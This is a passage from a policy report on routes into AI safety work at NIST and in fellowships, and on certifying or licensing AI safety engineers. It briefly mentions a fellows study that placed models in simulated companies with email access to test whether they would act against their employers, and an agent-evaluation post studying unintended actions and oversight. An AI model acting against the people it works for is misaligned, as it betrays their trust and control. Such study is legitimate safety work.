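The Professional Research Experience Program (PREP) is a much larger and more ordinary route. A NIST researcher who needs help on a project requests someone at a given level, from undergraduate to faculty member, and NIST sends the description to partner universities. For example, Michigan Tech's *PREP0004936 Research Associate* (2026) passes on a request for a scientist to work on AI in manufacturing and notes that the NIST sponsor wants recommendations. The full-time post requires only a bachelor's degree and runs for one year from November 2026.

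Under PREP, the university employs the researcher and pays the salary with money from NIST, through a five-year cooperative agreement. NIST's *PREP FAQs* says that PREP researchers are not NIST employees and must sign a guest researcher agreement. Undergraduates and graduate students must be enrolled full time at a partner university, and NIST pays the graduate students' tuition. Master's students can stay for up to three years and doctoral students for up to six, according to Tuskegee University, one of the universities that recruits for the programme. PREP also takes foreign nationals with a suitable visa, whereas CAISSI employs only US citizens.

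The pay is modest by the standards of AI companies. AcademicJobs' *Postdoctoral Fellow* (2026), a PREP vacancy from April, offers $82,000 to $89,000 a year. That is less than half the TechCongress stipend, although TechCongress wanted more experienced people.

The work varies widely. George Washington University's February posting, *PREP Research Associate* (2026), is for a project on the people and language models that label test data. Evaluators often ask one model to grade another's answers because it is faster and cheaper than paying people, but they need to know whether they can trust the grades. They usually check by having several graders label the same answers and seeing how often they agree.

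A high rate of agreement between a person's grades and a model's can be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person and a model each grade 100 answers, mark ten as harmful, and agree on 90. Two graders who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 82, so 90 is not much better. The model has also missed five of the ten answers that the person found harmful. NIST wanted the researcher to help design a study of this kind, develop a framework for labelling AI risks and contribute to a NIST report.

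A posting from August 2026 comes closest to safety engineering. George Washington University was recruiting a scientist to evaluate AI agents (systems that plan and take actions with software tools). The scientist would build test environments, measure how reliable the agents are and how well people can oversee them, and study failures such as unintended actions, misuse and security weaknesses.

In April, by contrast, George Washington University advertised a PREP post in NIST's AI programme for someone with a bachelor's degree in social science and an understanding of American politics. The duties included sorting public comments on NIST's "zero drafts" of standards and following news and legislation that might affect the programme. This is useful work, but someone could do it well without being able to evaluate a model. An employer who sees "PREP research associate, NIST AI programme" on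 a CV can't tell which kind of post the person held.

PREP researchers, who aren't NIST employees, can also directly influence the standards on which certificates and audits later depend. Morgan State University's *PREP0003709 Artificial Intelligence Standards Researcher* describes a one-year post. The researcher finds committees to which NIST should contribute, drafts the contributions, circulates them to NIST experts and argues for them at meetings, some of them international. The researcher may also edit a standard. Desired but not strictly required qualifications include a master's degree in computer science or equivalent experience, hands-on work on at least two machine-learning systems, and familiarity with guidelines such as the AI RMF.

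### Postdoctoral associates and guest researchers

The National Research Council (NRC) Research Associateship, which NIST runs with the National Academies, is for people who have recently finished a doctorate. According to NIST's *Postdoctoral Students (NRC Postdocs)*, applicants must be US citizens and must have held a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics for less than five years. They must find a NIST adviser and a research project before applying. Applications are due twice a year, in February and August.

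Associates become temporary federal employees for up to two years, paid at grade 11, step 1 of the government's general salary scale. They choose a research question with an adviser and work on it in NIST's laboratories, so they leave with publications and a supervisor who knows their work. The programme includes CAISI's Applied Systems team, which measures how AI performs in real workplaces and checks whether tests measure what they are supposed to. Engineers without a doctorate are not eligible, even if they have ten years' experience.

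"Guest researcher" is a broader category that covers people who work at NIST without being its employees, including everyone in PREP. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to get in touch about guest researcher arrangements, federal jobs and collaborations with non-profit organisations. The centre wanted software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biology, and people experienced in measurement. It also encouraged anyone else with "a passion for AI" to register. The invitation set no standard length of stay or salary for guest researchers, and the centre did not ask for training in safety engineering.

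### Direct hire

A direct hire works for NIST from the first day. CAISI, as the centre was then called, recruited technical staff this way for its Frontier Assessment team, which tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Federal agencies usually rate and rank applicants, but they may skip this step for jobs they struggle to fill. In the Frontier Assessment job notice, NIST cited "a severe shortage of candidates" and said it would refer every applicant who met the minimum requirements to the hiring official.

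The basic requirement for applicants seeking to test frontier models for the government was experience in information technology that demonstrated attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Applicants also needed at least one year of specialised experience in machine learning or software at the right level. Education could not count towards either requirement, but an IT certification could help to meet the basic one. A certificate in network administration could therefore help an applicant, while a doctorate in machine learning could count only through the work it involved. NIST did not require a credential in AI safety, and had little reason to add one when candidates were scarce.

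New staff might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment would end unless they received written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". This certification is not a professional credential. Officials may consider performance and conduct, but also the agency's needs and whether the person's work fits its goals. An excellent tester could therefore lose the job if, for instance, the agency no longer wanted models tested for the kind of risk that person works on.

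### Staffing and politics

In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the government was concentrating on people still on probation, who are easier to dismiss. Probation typically lasts for the first year in a federal job. The AI Safety Institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, which put them at risk however good their work was.

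By early March, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", and that the government had amended its memo on probationary employees to say that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss them. But the institute's director had already announced her departure and NIST had no permanent director, which people deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for a post at NIST would have noticed.

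In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of organisations joining the institute's research consortium. The change applied to consortium agreements, not employment contracts, and researchers could carry on doing much the same tests under another name. But it gave anyone who had recently put "AI safety" at the top of their CV a reason to reconsider using the term.

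The NRC associateship also had problems that spring. NIST had received all the application materials, but in May 2025 it told applicants that it was waiting for "more guidance" before it could notify those selected. A new PhD with another offer might have had to answer it before hearing from NIST.

Recruitment at the centre then picked up and stopped again within a year. CAISI called for expressions of interest in December 2025, and on 3 February 2026 it advertised a post on its Applied Systems team, according to a copy of the vacancy kept by FreshGovJobs (2026). By 30 September the careers page listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier assessment and partnerships, and each was "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no reason. The teams may have filled their vacancies, although the Associated Press described the division as tiny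 two months later. The page still advertised only one route into the centre, the NRC associateship, which had its next deadline in February 2027.

PREP kept recruiting for AI work through the summer. George Washington University advertised a post in August 2026 on AI for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, adding to those on agents and manufacturing. PREP may be less exposed to changes in federal hiring because the universities are the employers, but NIST still supplies the money, and Morgan State tells applicants for the standards post that extensions depend on available funds. Michigan Tech's manufacturing post belongs to NIST's group for AI research, measurement and standards, which is separate from CAISI, so a fellow there might never help test unreleased models, the work for which the centre is best known.

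### Bills to expand hiring

Two proposals in Congress would change who can work on AI at NIST. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in February. PolicySoup's bill tracker shows it still in committee. NIST already has a special authority to hire up to 15 "critical technical experts". The bill text published by the Senate Commerce Committee would raise the limit to 30 and keep the authority in place until the end of 2035.

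S. 3952 would also put temporary fellows under closer supervision. It defines them as fellows, contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow starts AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have to sign a statement that the fellow will not perform any "inherently governmental function", the legal term for work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may do it, such as making decisions that commit the government. The agency would send a copy of the statement to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees within 30 days. Each year, the agency's inspector general would check how many fellows the agency uses, what they do, who pays them and whether everyone is following the rule.

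PREP researchers would probably count as temporary fellows because universities employ them, while NRC associates would not, because they join the federal service. Someone who measures how often an AI agent fails should be able to sign the statement easily. The standards researcher at Morgan State is a harder case, since drafting NIST's contributions and defending them at an international meeting comes close to speaking for the government. NIST could have an employee approve each contribution, but this would take up the staff time that the fellow was supposed to save.

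A fellow whose salary comes from an AI company, or from a donor with strong views about AI, could influence the tests of the company's models. To guard against funders' influence, TechCongress does not accept money from technology companies, limits any one funder to 20 per cent of its budget and gives funders no say in selection or placement. Under S. 3952, an inspector general would audit such arrangements instead of relying on the organisation's word. Neither the signed statement nor the audit would test whether a fellow is competent.

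The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give NIST's AI centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year for it. The centre could appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. It would report to Congress each year on its staffing gaps and whether fellowships or secondments could fill them. At TechCongress's rate of $190,000 per person, the full $20 million would pay about 105 people, leaving nothing for computing, offices or benefits.

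Neither bill would create a fellowship in safety engineering or specify what such an engineer should know. However, S. 3952 would have the centre draw up a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, in consultation with the Secretary of Labor. The list could include AI safety engineering, and someone would then have to define the occupation.

### Fellowships outside government

AI companies run fellowships with a much narrower purpose, which is to produce research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes a pilot programme that OpenAI announced in April for external researchers. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI provides a monthly stipend, computing power and mentors, and expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Subjects include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and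 severe misuse.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, OpenAI's fellows receive credits for using its models but have no access to its internal systems. CAISSI's testers, by contrast, see some models before release. An OpenAI fellow is more likely to learn how to design a good experiment than how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to sell.

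Anthropic's programme is similar but has a longer record. Fellows spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. In one project described by Anthropic, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information, to test whether they would act against their employers. Other fellows developed a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes towards an answer, and released the tools for others to use. An engineer could use both kinds of work in a safety case, as evidence of how a model behaves under pressure or why it gave a certain answer. MATS, an educational non-profit, runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, and scheduled its autumn 2026 session for just ten weeks.

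Policy fellowships train people for a different kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, a part-time, five-month program that pays $5,000 in total and helps each fellow turn a policy idea into action by meeting decision-makers and building coalitions. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* indicates the demand for places. NIST reported a severe shortage of candidates for a technical job that same year, which is compatible with this demand because many people who could write a good policy memo could not build an evaluation of a frontier model.

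Other government programs, in the United States and abroad, fund different stages of a career. The National Science Foundation's CyberAICorps scholarships pay for the degrees of students who commit to a period of government work afterward. In Europe, StandICT.eu uses EU funds to give experts grants for their work on technical standards committees. These experts usually keep their existing jobs, whereas the standards researcher at NIST works on standards full time. The grants cost less per person, but experts employed in the industry may also represent their employers' interests on the committees.

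### Where fellows go next

The best evidence on how fellowships affect careers comes from outside AI. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, followed more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes and compared those who became fellows with finalists who did not. In the year after the fellowship ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap later shrank but persisted for at least eight years after the fellowship began.

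Comparing fellows with finalists is better than counting how many fellows stay, because people who apply for public service often want a government career anyway. The researchers also accounted for the share of each group already working in government. Suppose 20 per cent of both groups worked in government before the fellowship, and 60 per cent of fellows and 30 per cent of finalists did afterwards. The fellows' share would have risen by 40 points and the finalists' by 10, giving an estimated effect of 30 points. The estimate would still be too high if the selectors had picked the people whose interest in government was going to grow the most even without the fellowship.

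It is hard to know how far this applies to AI engineers. None of the four programmes specialised in AI, and their fellows did not usually have offers from AI companies at several times a government salary. One of the four, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, was long the federal government's main scheme for recruiting people with advanced degrees, but President Trump ordered it closed in February 2025. The People Lab measured the effect in years when fellows could usually move into a government job, whereas CAISSI had no jobs to offer in September 2026.

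TechCongress has figures for its congressional fellows but not for the AI Safety Fellowship. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that the organisation had placed 130 people in Congress by the end of 2025, and that 35 of them (27 per cent) had gone on to full-time jobs there. It also reports that more than two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector, which includes federal agencies and state governments as well as Congress. Neither figure comes with a comparison group. The five fellows who took staff jobs in 2025 now cover subjects such as AI, export controls, cybersecurity and consumer protection. They will write laws about AI systems and question the people who build them, but will not build or test the systems.

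Some people move from a policy fellowship into technical work. IFP's *Jason Liang*, a profile from a Washington think tank, describes a former product manager at Scale AI who became a technology policy fellow in the House of Representatives and then joined CAISI's technical staff, where he evaluates models for national security risks. He already had a degree in computer science and mathematics, so he probably brought his technical skills to the fellowship and learned about government there.

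Company fellowships lead mostly to jobs at companies. Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's announcement, reports that more than 80 per cent of the first group produced papers and more than 40 per cent joined Anthropic as full-time employees. This is an excellent way to recruit, because each side has had four months to judge the other on real work, which tells an employer more than most examinations could. But most of what Anthropic learns about a fellow stays inside Anthropic, so another company or a regulator would have to rely on the paper and a reference.

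### Whether fellowships assess competence

These programmes assess people mainly at the start, and not always on technical grounds, and none ends with an independent examination. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, writes that in its early years TechCongress could recognise technologists by their degrees or work in science or engineering. It has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers, because Congress needed people who understood how technology affects housing or health care. This makes sense for a fellowship that Khan compares to "a master's in Congress", but a licensing board couldn't do the same because it has to apply one definition to everybody.

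Written applications are also becoming less informative. NIST asked applicants for the Frontier Assessment job to certify that they had answered its questions in their own words, without AI. Khan thinks a ban would not stop people from using AI and instead asks applicants not to overuse it, because everyone has the same models and the essays start to reveal less about the people who submit them. Selectors then have to rely more on interviews and references.

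Fellowship supervisors see much of a person's work, but they judge it for their own purposes. In 2018, TechCongress evaluated its first three classes to learn how the fellows had found the experience and how much they had contributed to their offices' work on technology policy. A fellow can be very useful to a senator without being able to find the flaw in a safety case. A supervisor at NIST can judge whether a contribution to a report is good enough to publish, but has no reason to check whether its author could also analyse the hazards of a hospital's triage software.

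A published paper or benchmark is better evidence because outsiders can examine it, but it covers one subject, usually has several authors, and may not show much about how any one of them would handle an unfamiliar system. The August posting for a scientist to evaluate AI agents shows how far current routes are from a standard. The scientist would study failures and human oversight, which are central to safety engineering, but "AI safety" is only one of several subjects that would meet the same requirement. The posting does not mention hazard analysis or safety cases, and someone could spend a productive year in the post without doing either.

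## How certification works and which certificates cover AI safety

A hospital that wants an engineer to check its AI triage assistant probably can't judge the applicants itself. A former fellow may bring a good reference, but the hospital doesn't know how high the supervisor's standards were. A certificate from an independent body would help if competent engineers can usually get it and others usually can't.

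### How certificates help employers

Job applicants know more about their own ability than employers do. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, divide this kind of problem into selection (whom to choose) and monitoring (whether the chosen supplier keeps its promises). A single customer can't make enough observations to judge some qualities, such as whether a model treats different groups fairly. Other qualities, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system, can't be seen from outside. A certifier can gather the evidence once for every employer or customer. Certification may also change behaviour, because people have more reason to meet a standard when others can see that they have met it.

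A certificate's value to an employer, such as a hospital, depends on how well the examination separates competent candidates from the others. Suppose that 1,000 people want to work as AI safety engineers and 300 of them are competent (the figures are invented). If they all take a demanding examination that passes 90 per cent of the competent candidates and 10 per cent of the others, 340 people get the certificate and 79 per cent of them are competent. If they take an easy examination that passes 90 per cent of the competent candidates and 80 per cent of the others, 830 people get the certificate and only 33 per cent of them are competent, compared with 30 per cent if the hospital picked applicants at random.

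The certificate can become even less reliable, because competent engineers have little reason to pay for one that employers have stopped trusting. If half of these engineers no longer apply, only 19 per cent of certificate holders are competent, compared with 54 per cent of people without one. The hospital should then prefer applicants without the certificate.

Cihon and colleagues call this failure, in which people hold the certificate without meeting its criteria, "symbol-substance decoupling". A certificate can also fail through "means-ends decoupling", when every holder meets the criteria but the criteria don't serve the purpose. For instance, an exam could reliably identify people who can multiply the three scores in an FMEA table. In the hospital example, that calculation ranked an inaccurate waiting-room screen above a missed case of sepsis.

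There is some evidence that certification can work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in which certified companies were more likely to have the practices it requires, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. But well-run companies may be more likely to apply for certification. The studies are also about companies, whereas an engineer's certificate concerns one person's skill.

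### From the job to the examination

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people, from welders to data protection officers. ISO (2026) published the third edition in March. The standard sets rules for how certifiers determine what a welder or an engineer should know and how they test it, but doesn't specify the knowledge itself. The final draft of the new edition (iTeh Standards, *Conformity assessment*) suggests that certification can compensate for differences in education when technology changes quickly. This fits AI safety, where people with the same job title may have studied different subjects.

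The certifier begins by analysing the job. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, which the Bahamian standards agency circulated for comment as *DBNS ISO/IEC 17024:2012* (BBSQ, 2022), requires it to identify the tasks, the competence each needs, any prerequisites, the content of the examination and how often holders should renew. At the hospital, one task might be to decide what the software does when a temperature is missing. An engineer would need to see how the missing reading could delay treatment, so the examination might provide a control diagram and ask candidates to describe how that could happen. Without a job analysis, examiners may test whatever is easiest to mark, such as the names of the AI RMF's four functions.

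The certifier must also involve experts and give everyone with a significant interest a fair say, without letting any group dominate. Otherwise a training company could write the examination around its own course, or AI developers could leave out questions about when a model is too dangerous to release.

The results go into a body of knowledge, which lists what candidates should study. IAPP (2025), a professional association for privacy and AI governance, bases its list on large surveys of practitioners and promises not to test anything else, which protects candidates from arbitrary questions. However, a survey in a young field records what people do now, so hazard analysis may be left out if few AI safety engineers do it.

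The examination has to be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning scores don't depend on the date, the version of the test or the examiner. A multiple-choice test on definitions could be very reliable and still be a poor measure of whether a candidate can find a hazard. The certifier also has to check candidates' identities, stop questions from leaking and keep statistics on how each examination performs.

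The new edition adds rules for certifiers that use AI, for example to mark answers or watch candidates. These certifiers must monitor the AI, check its results with subject experts, keep a human overseeing it and tell candidates when they are dealing with AI.

### Keeping the certificate honest

A school that examines its own students has a reason to pass them, because they are its customers. ISO/IEC 17024 allows one organisation to both teach and certify, but treats the combination as a threat to impartiality. The certifier may not suggest that taking its course makes the certificate easier to get, or require that course if an equivalent exists elsewhere. Under the 2012 edition, the people who decide whether to award a certificate must not have taught or examined the candidate, and trainers normally may not examine their former students for two years. The final draft of the new edition replaces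 the fixed period with a requirement that the certifier show how it controls the conflict of interest.

IAPP, for example, separates teaching from examining. According to its *Certification FAQs*, its instructors teach from the same list of topics that the examiners use but cannot see the examinations.

Many certifiers also require experience, because some people who do well in examinations do poor work. Renewal is meant to ensure that certified people keep their knowledge up to date. Neither requirement gives much protection if the certifier accepts an employer's letter without further checks, because an employer that advertises its certified staff wants them to stay certified.

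A certifier also needs written grounds for withdrawing a certificate. If a certified engineer invents the results of the hospital's trial with nurses, the hospital may dismiss the engineer, but the next employer will still find a valid certificate unless somebody complains and the certifier acts. ISO/IEC 17024 requires criteria for suspension and withdrawal, and certifiers must confirm on request whether a certificate is current. But BBSQ's text requires a code of conduct only "when applicable", so a scheme could have rules about late renewal but none about concealing a hazard.

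Finally, an accreditation body checks the certifier. In the United States this is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and in Ireland it is the Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB). INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment* gives an example from European law, which requires approval for people who weld certain pressure equipment or test the welds. They can get this approval through a certifier with ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation. A factory that buys a boiler can't easily see a crack inside a weld, so it relies on the welder's certificate and, indirectly, on the accreditor. Welding examiners can cut a weld open to inspect it. Accreditors can check that a certifier of AI safety engineers followed a sound procedure, but they can't supply a similar test for a safety case.

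### Functional safety certificates under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires organisations to ensure that people who work on safety systems are competent, but it doesn't require a particular certificate. Testing companies have built a large business on that requirement. The German company TÜV Rheinland reports in *Functional Safety Training & Cybersecurity* that more than 30,000 engineers have taken its courses in functional safety and cybersecurity.

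According to TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer*, a candidate for the title "FS Engineer" normally needs an engineering degree, three years of practical experience in functional safety, a completed course and a pass in its final examination. There are separate courses for subjects such as machinery, cars, hardware and software design under IEC 61508, and hazard and risk assessment in process plants. Candidates with less experience may take the examination early, but they get the certificate only once they have worked for three years.

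Other certifiers weigh experience differently. TÜV NORD, a separate German company, awards its first certificate after a three-day workshop and a written exam. Each of its two higher certificates requires at least two more years of practice, and for the second level the company also evaluates a form describing the candidate's work. For its expert certificate, exida has asked for ten years of experience, or seven from candidates with a bachelor's degree in engineering. A hospital comparing two "certified" functional safety engineers might therefore find that one qualified through a three-day workshop and an exam, while the other needed at least seven years of experience.

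TÜV Rheinland doesn't grant the certificate to people who only take the examination, however experienced they are. Partner companies can run the courses, but TÜV Rheinland approves the trainers and the examination papers, which partly separates teaching from certifying. However, candidates pay the course provider to retake the examination, so the provider earns money from both courses and retakes.

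Renewal is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy this model for AI. The first certificate lasts five years, and the holder can extend it for another five with a letter from an employer or customer, a form describing recent projects and €400. After that, the holder has to pass the examination again, and the new certificate lasts ten years. On the same schedule, someone who passed an AI examination in 2016 would not have been tested again until 2026, although researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

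This matters less for valves and relays, which don't change much in ten years. Cihon and colleagues recommend that AI certifiers emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training, and update the technical ones as AI changes. For a safety engineer, the lasting criteria could include hazard analysis and the structure of a safety case. Certification in methods for testing models would need to be renewed much more often.

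### Auditors of AI management

A company can also get a certificate for how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation holds the certificate, and the relevant skill is that of the auditor who inspects the organisation.

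ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the firms that carry out these audits. It adds AI-specific rules, including some on auditors' competence, to the general standard for auditing management systems. The firm must assemble a team that understands auditing, AI and the client's business, though no single auditor needs to be an expert in all three.

At the hospital, an auditor would ask for the triage assistant's risk assessment, find out who approved it and check that somebody reads the monthly figures. If the hospital's rules required a test of every retrained model and one record were missing, the auditor would report it. But the auditor would not normally rerun the model on 10,000 patient records. A hospital that set a poor limit on missed heart attacks, but carefully followed its own procedure for checking it, might well pass.

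Audit skills are useful for safety because many of the scenarios found with STPA begin with management decisions, such as rewarding short assessment times. An auditor could find that reward in the hospital's performance targets, but deciding whether it makes nurses skip a second temperature reading takes hazard analysis and some knowledge of emergency departments.

Training in ISO/IEC 42001 ranges from DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Requirements Course*, a half-day, self-paced online introduction, to lead auditor courses that often last several days and end with an examination. Neither is enough to make someone a competent auditor. The audit firm still has to confirm that the person can do the job, usually by watching them on real audits.

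### CMMC and the step from voluntary to compulsory

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how a voluntary NIST document can come to support a compulsory scheme and a paid occupation. In 2015, NIST published Special Publication 800-171, which lists ways to protect sensitive government information on outside organisations' computers. The US defence department made it binding on its contractors by writing it into their contracts, and required them to comply by the end of 2017. At first, the department largely relied on companies to report honestly whether they complied. Government auditors later found contractors whose systems did not meet the requirements.

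The US Department of Defense designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether its contractors protect sensitive government information. The programme's rules took effect in December 2024 and began to appear in contracts in November 2025. A company can't win a contract without the CMMC status it requires. At Level 2, a company has to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Some contracts allow the company to assess itself, while others require an outside assessment every three years. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can get a conditional certificate if none of its faults are disqualifying, but it must then fix most of them within 180 days.

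These assessments created work for a new group of specialists. They first take an approved course and pass an examination to become certified professionals. To become certified assessors, they need further training, another examination, three years of experience in cybersecurity, a year in auditing or assessment, and a background check. The organisation that certifies them must meet ISO/IEC 17024. Assessors may not assess a company they helped to prepare within the previous three years. People without these certificates can still work in cybersecurity and help companies prepare, but they can't carry out the official assessment.

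CMMC therefore has the whole chain, and customers who have to pay for it. The engineers who secure a contractor's computers don't need a licence or a CMMC certificate, because the scheme relies on checking their work.

The AI RMF would be harder to turn into a certification scheme than NIST's cybersecurity document was. An assessor can check whether a company meets a requirement in the cybersecurity document, such as a second proof of identity when an administrator logs in, and NIST publishes a companion guide on how to assess each requirement. The AI RMF has no pass mark, so someone would first have to turn it into requirements that two assessors would judge in the same way. It took about ten years to get from the NIST cybersecurity document to CMMC rules in contracts. If an AI scheme took as long, its requirements would be written for systems that were no longer in use when it began.

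NIST does not appear to recognise any course on the AI RMF, so a certificate with "NIST AI RMF" in its title can't show that NIST has judged the holder competent.

### Current certificates in AI

Five organisations offer most of the certificates that an AI safety engineer might consider. They include ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers; the IEEE, an engineering association; the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group; and UL Solutions, an American testing company.

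| Certificate | Main subject | Entry requirements | Assessment | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, AI Governance Professional (AIGP) | Law, policy and the management of AI | None | 100 multiple-choice questions | Not a main topic |
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | Auditing AI systems and their controls | An audit or accounting credential, such as ISACA's CISA | Multiple-choice examination | Not a main topic |
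| ISACA, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | Managing the security of AI | A security credential, CISM or CISSP | Multiple-choice examination | Mainly security threats |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, for professionals | Accountability, transparency, privacy and bias | Some experience of using AI at work | Examination | Mainly ethical risks |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) | AI safety, security and governance | None | Online examination | Risk management in general |
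| UL Solutions, ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Course | Examination | Part of the safety process taught |
| UL Solutions, UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous vehicles and robots | Four-day course | Two-hour examination | Risk assessment and safety cases |

The AIGP has the lowest barrier to entry. The exam costs $799, or $649 for members, and lasts two and three-quarter hours, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, says that only 85 of the 100 questions count and about 30 per cent are tied to case studies. Holders can renew every two years without retaking the exam, but they need 20 credits of continuing education and, unless they are members, must pay a $250 fee.

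According to IAPP's handbook, ANAB accredits four of the association's privacy certificates under ISO/IEC 17024, but not the AIGP. The handbook adds that the AIGP follows "the same rigorous policies and procedures". This may be true, but nobody outside the association has confirmed it as ANAB has for the four privacy certificates.

In an article arguing for an AI governance profession, the IAPP also predicts that employers will need "hundreds of thousands" of such people "in short order". The association sells the training and the examination, so this prediction is partly advertising. When it launched the examination, it reported that more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, a figure that shows interest rather than how many have passed. Its most useful evidence comes from privacy, where demand grew sharply after regulators began requiring organisations to appoint qualified people.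 A legal requirement also drove demand for CMMC.

The UL certificates come closest to safety engineering. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. UL Solutions' *ISO/PAS 8800:2024* describes a two-day course, priced at $1,350 for 2027, that covers machine learning, computer vision, generative AI and the documents that go into a safety case. UL Solutions also offers a certificate in ISO 21448, the standard for accidents that happen without a malfunction. UL Solutions' *UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professional Training in ISO 21448:2022* lists the two-and-a-half-day training at $1,690.

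The course on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is longer, at four days. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Certified Autonomy Safety Professional Training* covers topics including risk assessment, testing, maintenance and how vehicles and robots interact with people. People who complete the course can then choose to take the exam, so attendance alone doesn't certify them.

Few people hold these certificates. A public list from UL Solutions, with entries up to mid-2026, contains 104 professional certificates for ISO/PAS 8800 and three at the higher, expert level. The company's older list for UL 4600 has 38 names, and 18 of those certificates were due to expire by the end of November 2026 unless the holders renewed them. Employers can easily check a CV against the published names and expiry dates, but the group is still too small to show whether certified engineers build safer vehicles than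 their uncertified colleagues.

Holders renew their certificates every three years. UL Solutions' *Guide to Professional and eXpert Personnel Recertification* allows those at the professional level to do so by retaking the examination (pass mark 70 per cent), repeating the training, giving 15 hours of instruction, submitting a case study or publishing two articles. Teaching and writing may keep an engineer up to date, but neither necessarily shows that the engineer can still analyse an unfamiliar system.

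The expert level tests more of this. Candidates need at least five years of experience with the relevant standard and must complete a two-hour oral interview. The interviewer can change the facts halfway through, for instance by removing a sensor or adding a driver who trusts the car too much, and watch how the candidate responds. Such interviews are expensive, and two interviewers may disagree about the same candidate, which is probably one reason most large certifiers prefer multiple-choice questions.

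A two-day course is also short, since STPA alone takes supervised practice to learn. The UL certificates are probably most useful for people who already know either safety engineering or AI and want to learn the other.

The hospital would still not find a certificate for this job. An AIGP holder could explain which laws apply to the triage assistant, and an AAIA holder could check whether the hospital follows its own rules. A functional safety engineer could notice the missing thermometer, and a holder of the UL certificate in ISO/PAS 8800 would know something about training data, though from examples about cars. To cover the whole safety case, the hospital would have to hire several of these people or test the applicants itself.

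## The case for licensing AI engineers

Engineers can build a hospital's triage assistant without any of these certificates, and holding them doesn't give an engineer the power to stop an employer from releasing it. Supporters of licensing want to change both. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She wants the law to require a licence to build commercial AI products, as it does to practise medicine. Other supporters would extend the existing American engineering licence to AI, or create a new profession whose members approve AI systems.

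### Sharma's argument

Sharma argues that AI does harm mainly because of decisions engineers make while building it. Her first example is the rush in 2020 to develop AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of them within months, and some went from first design to use on patients in four weeks. A review she cites found that none of 62 models for reading chest X-rays and CT scans was fit for clinical use. The developers had used poor data and made basic mistakes in training and testing. Sharma classes these as technical errors, and the sale of unfinished products to desperate hospitals as an ethical one. Users usually can't see or undo such errors, so she wants to prevent them during development.

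Ethical errors can be hard to recognise. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Black and white defendants with the same high score were about equally likely to reoffend, but among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score. Researchers showed that no program could be fair by both measures when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose between the measures, and Sharma points out that engineers already make such choices, often without any training in them. A licensing examination couldn't settle which measure to use, but it could test whether candidates recognise that there is a choice to make and know whom to consult.

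One objection to licensing engineers is that executives decide what to build and when to release it. In an earlier article, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma answers that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or wise. She compares them to hospital administrators, who set budgets but can't make doctors treat patients so hastily that it amounts to malpractice. She wants AI engineers to be in the same position as those doctors, but managers at AI companies can currently overrule them.

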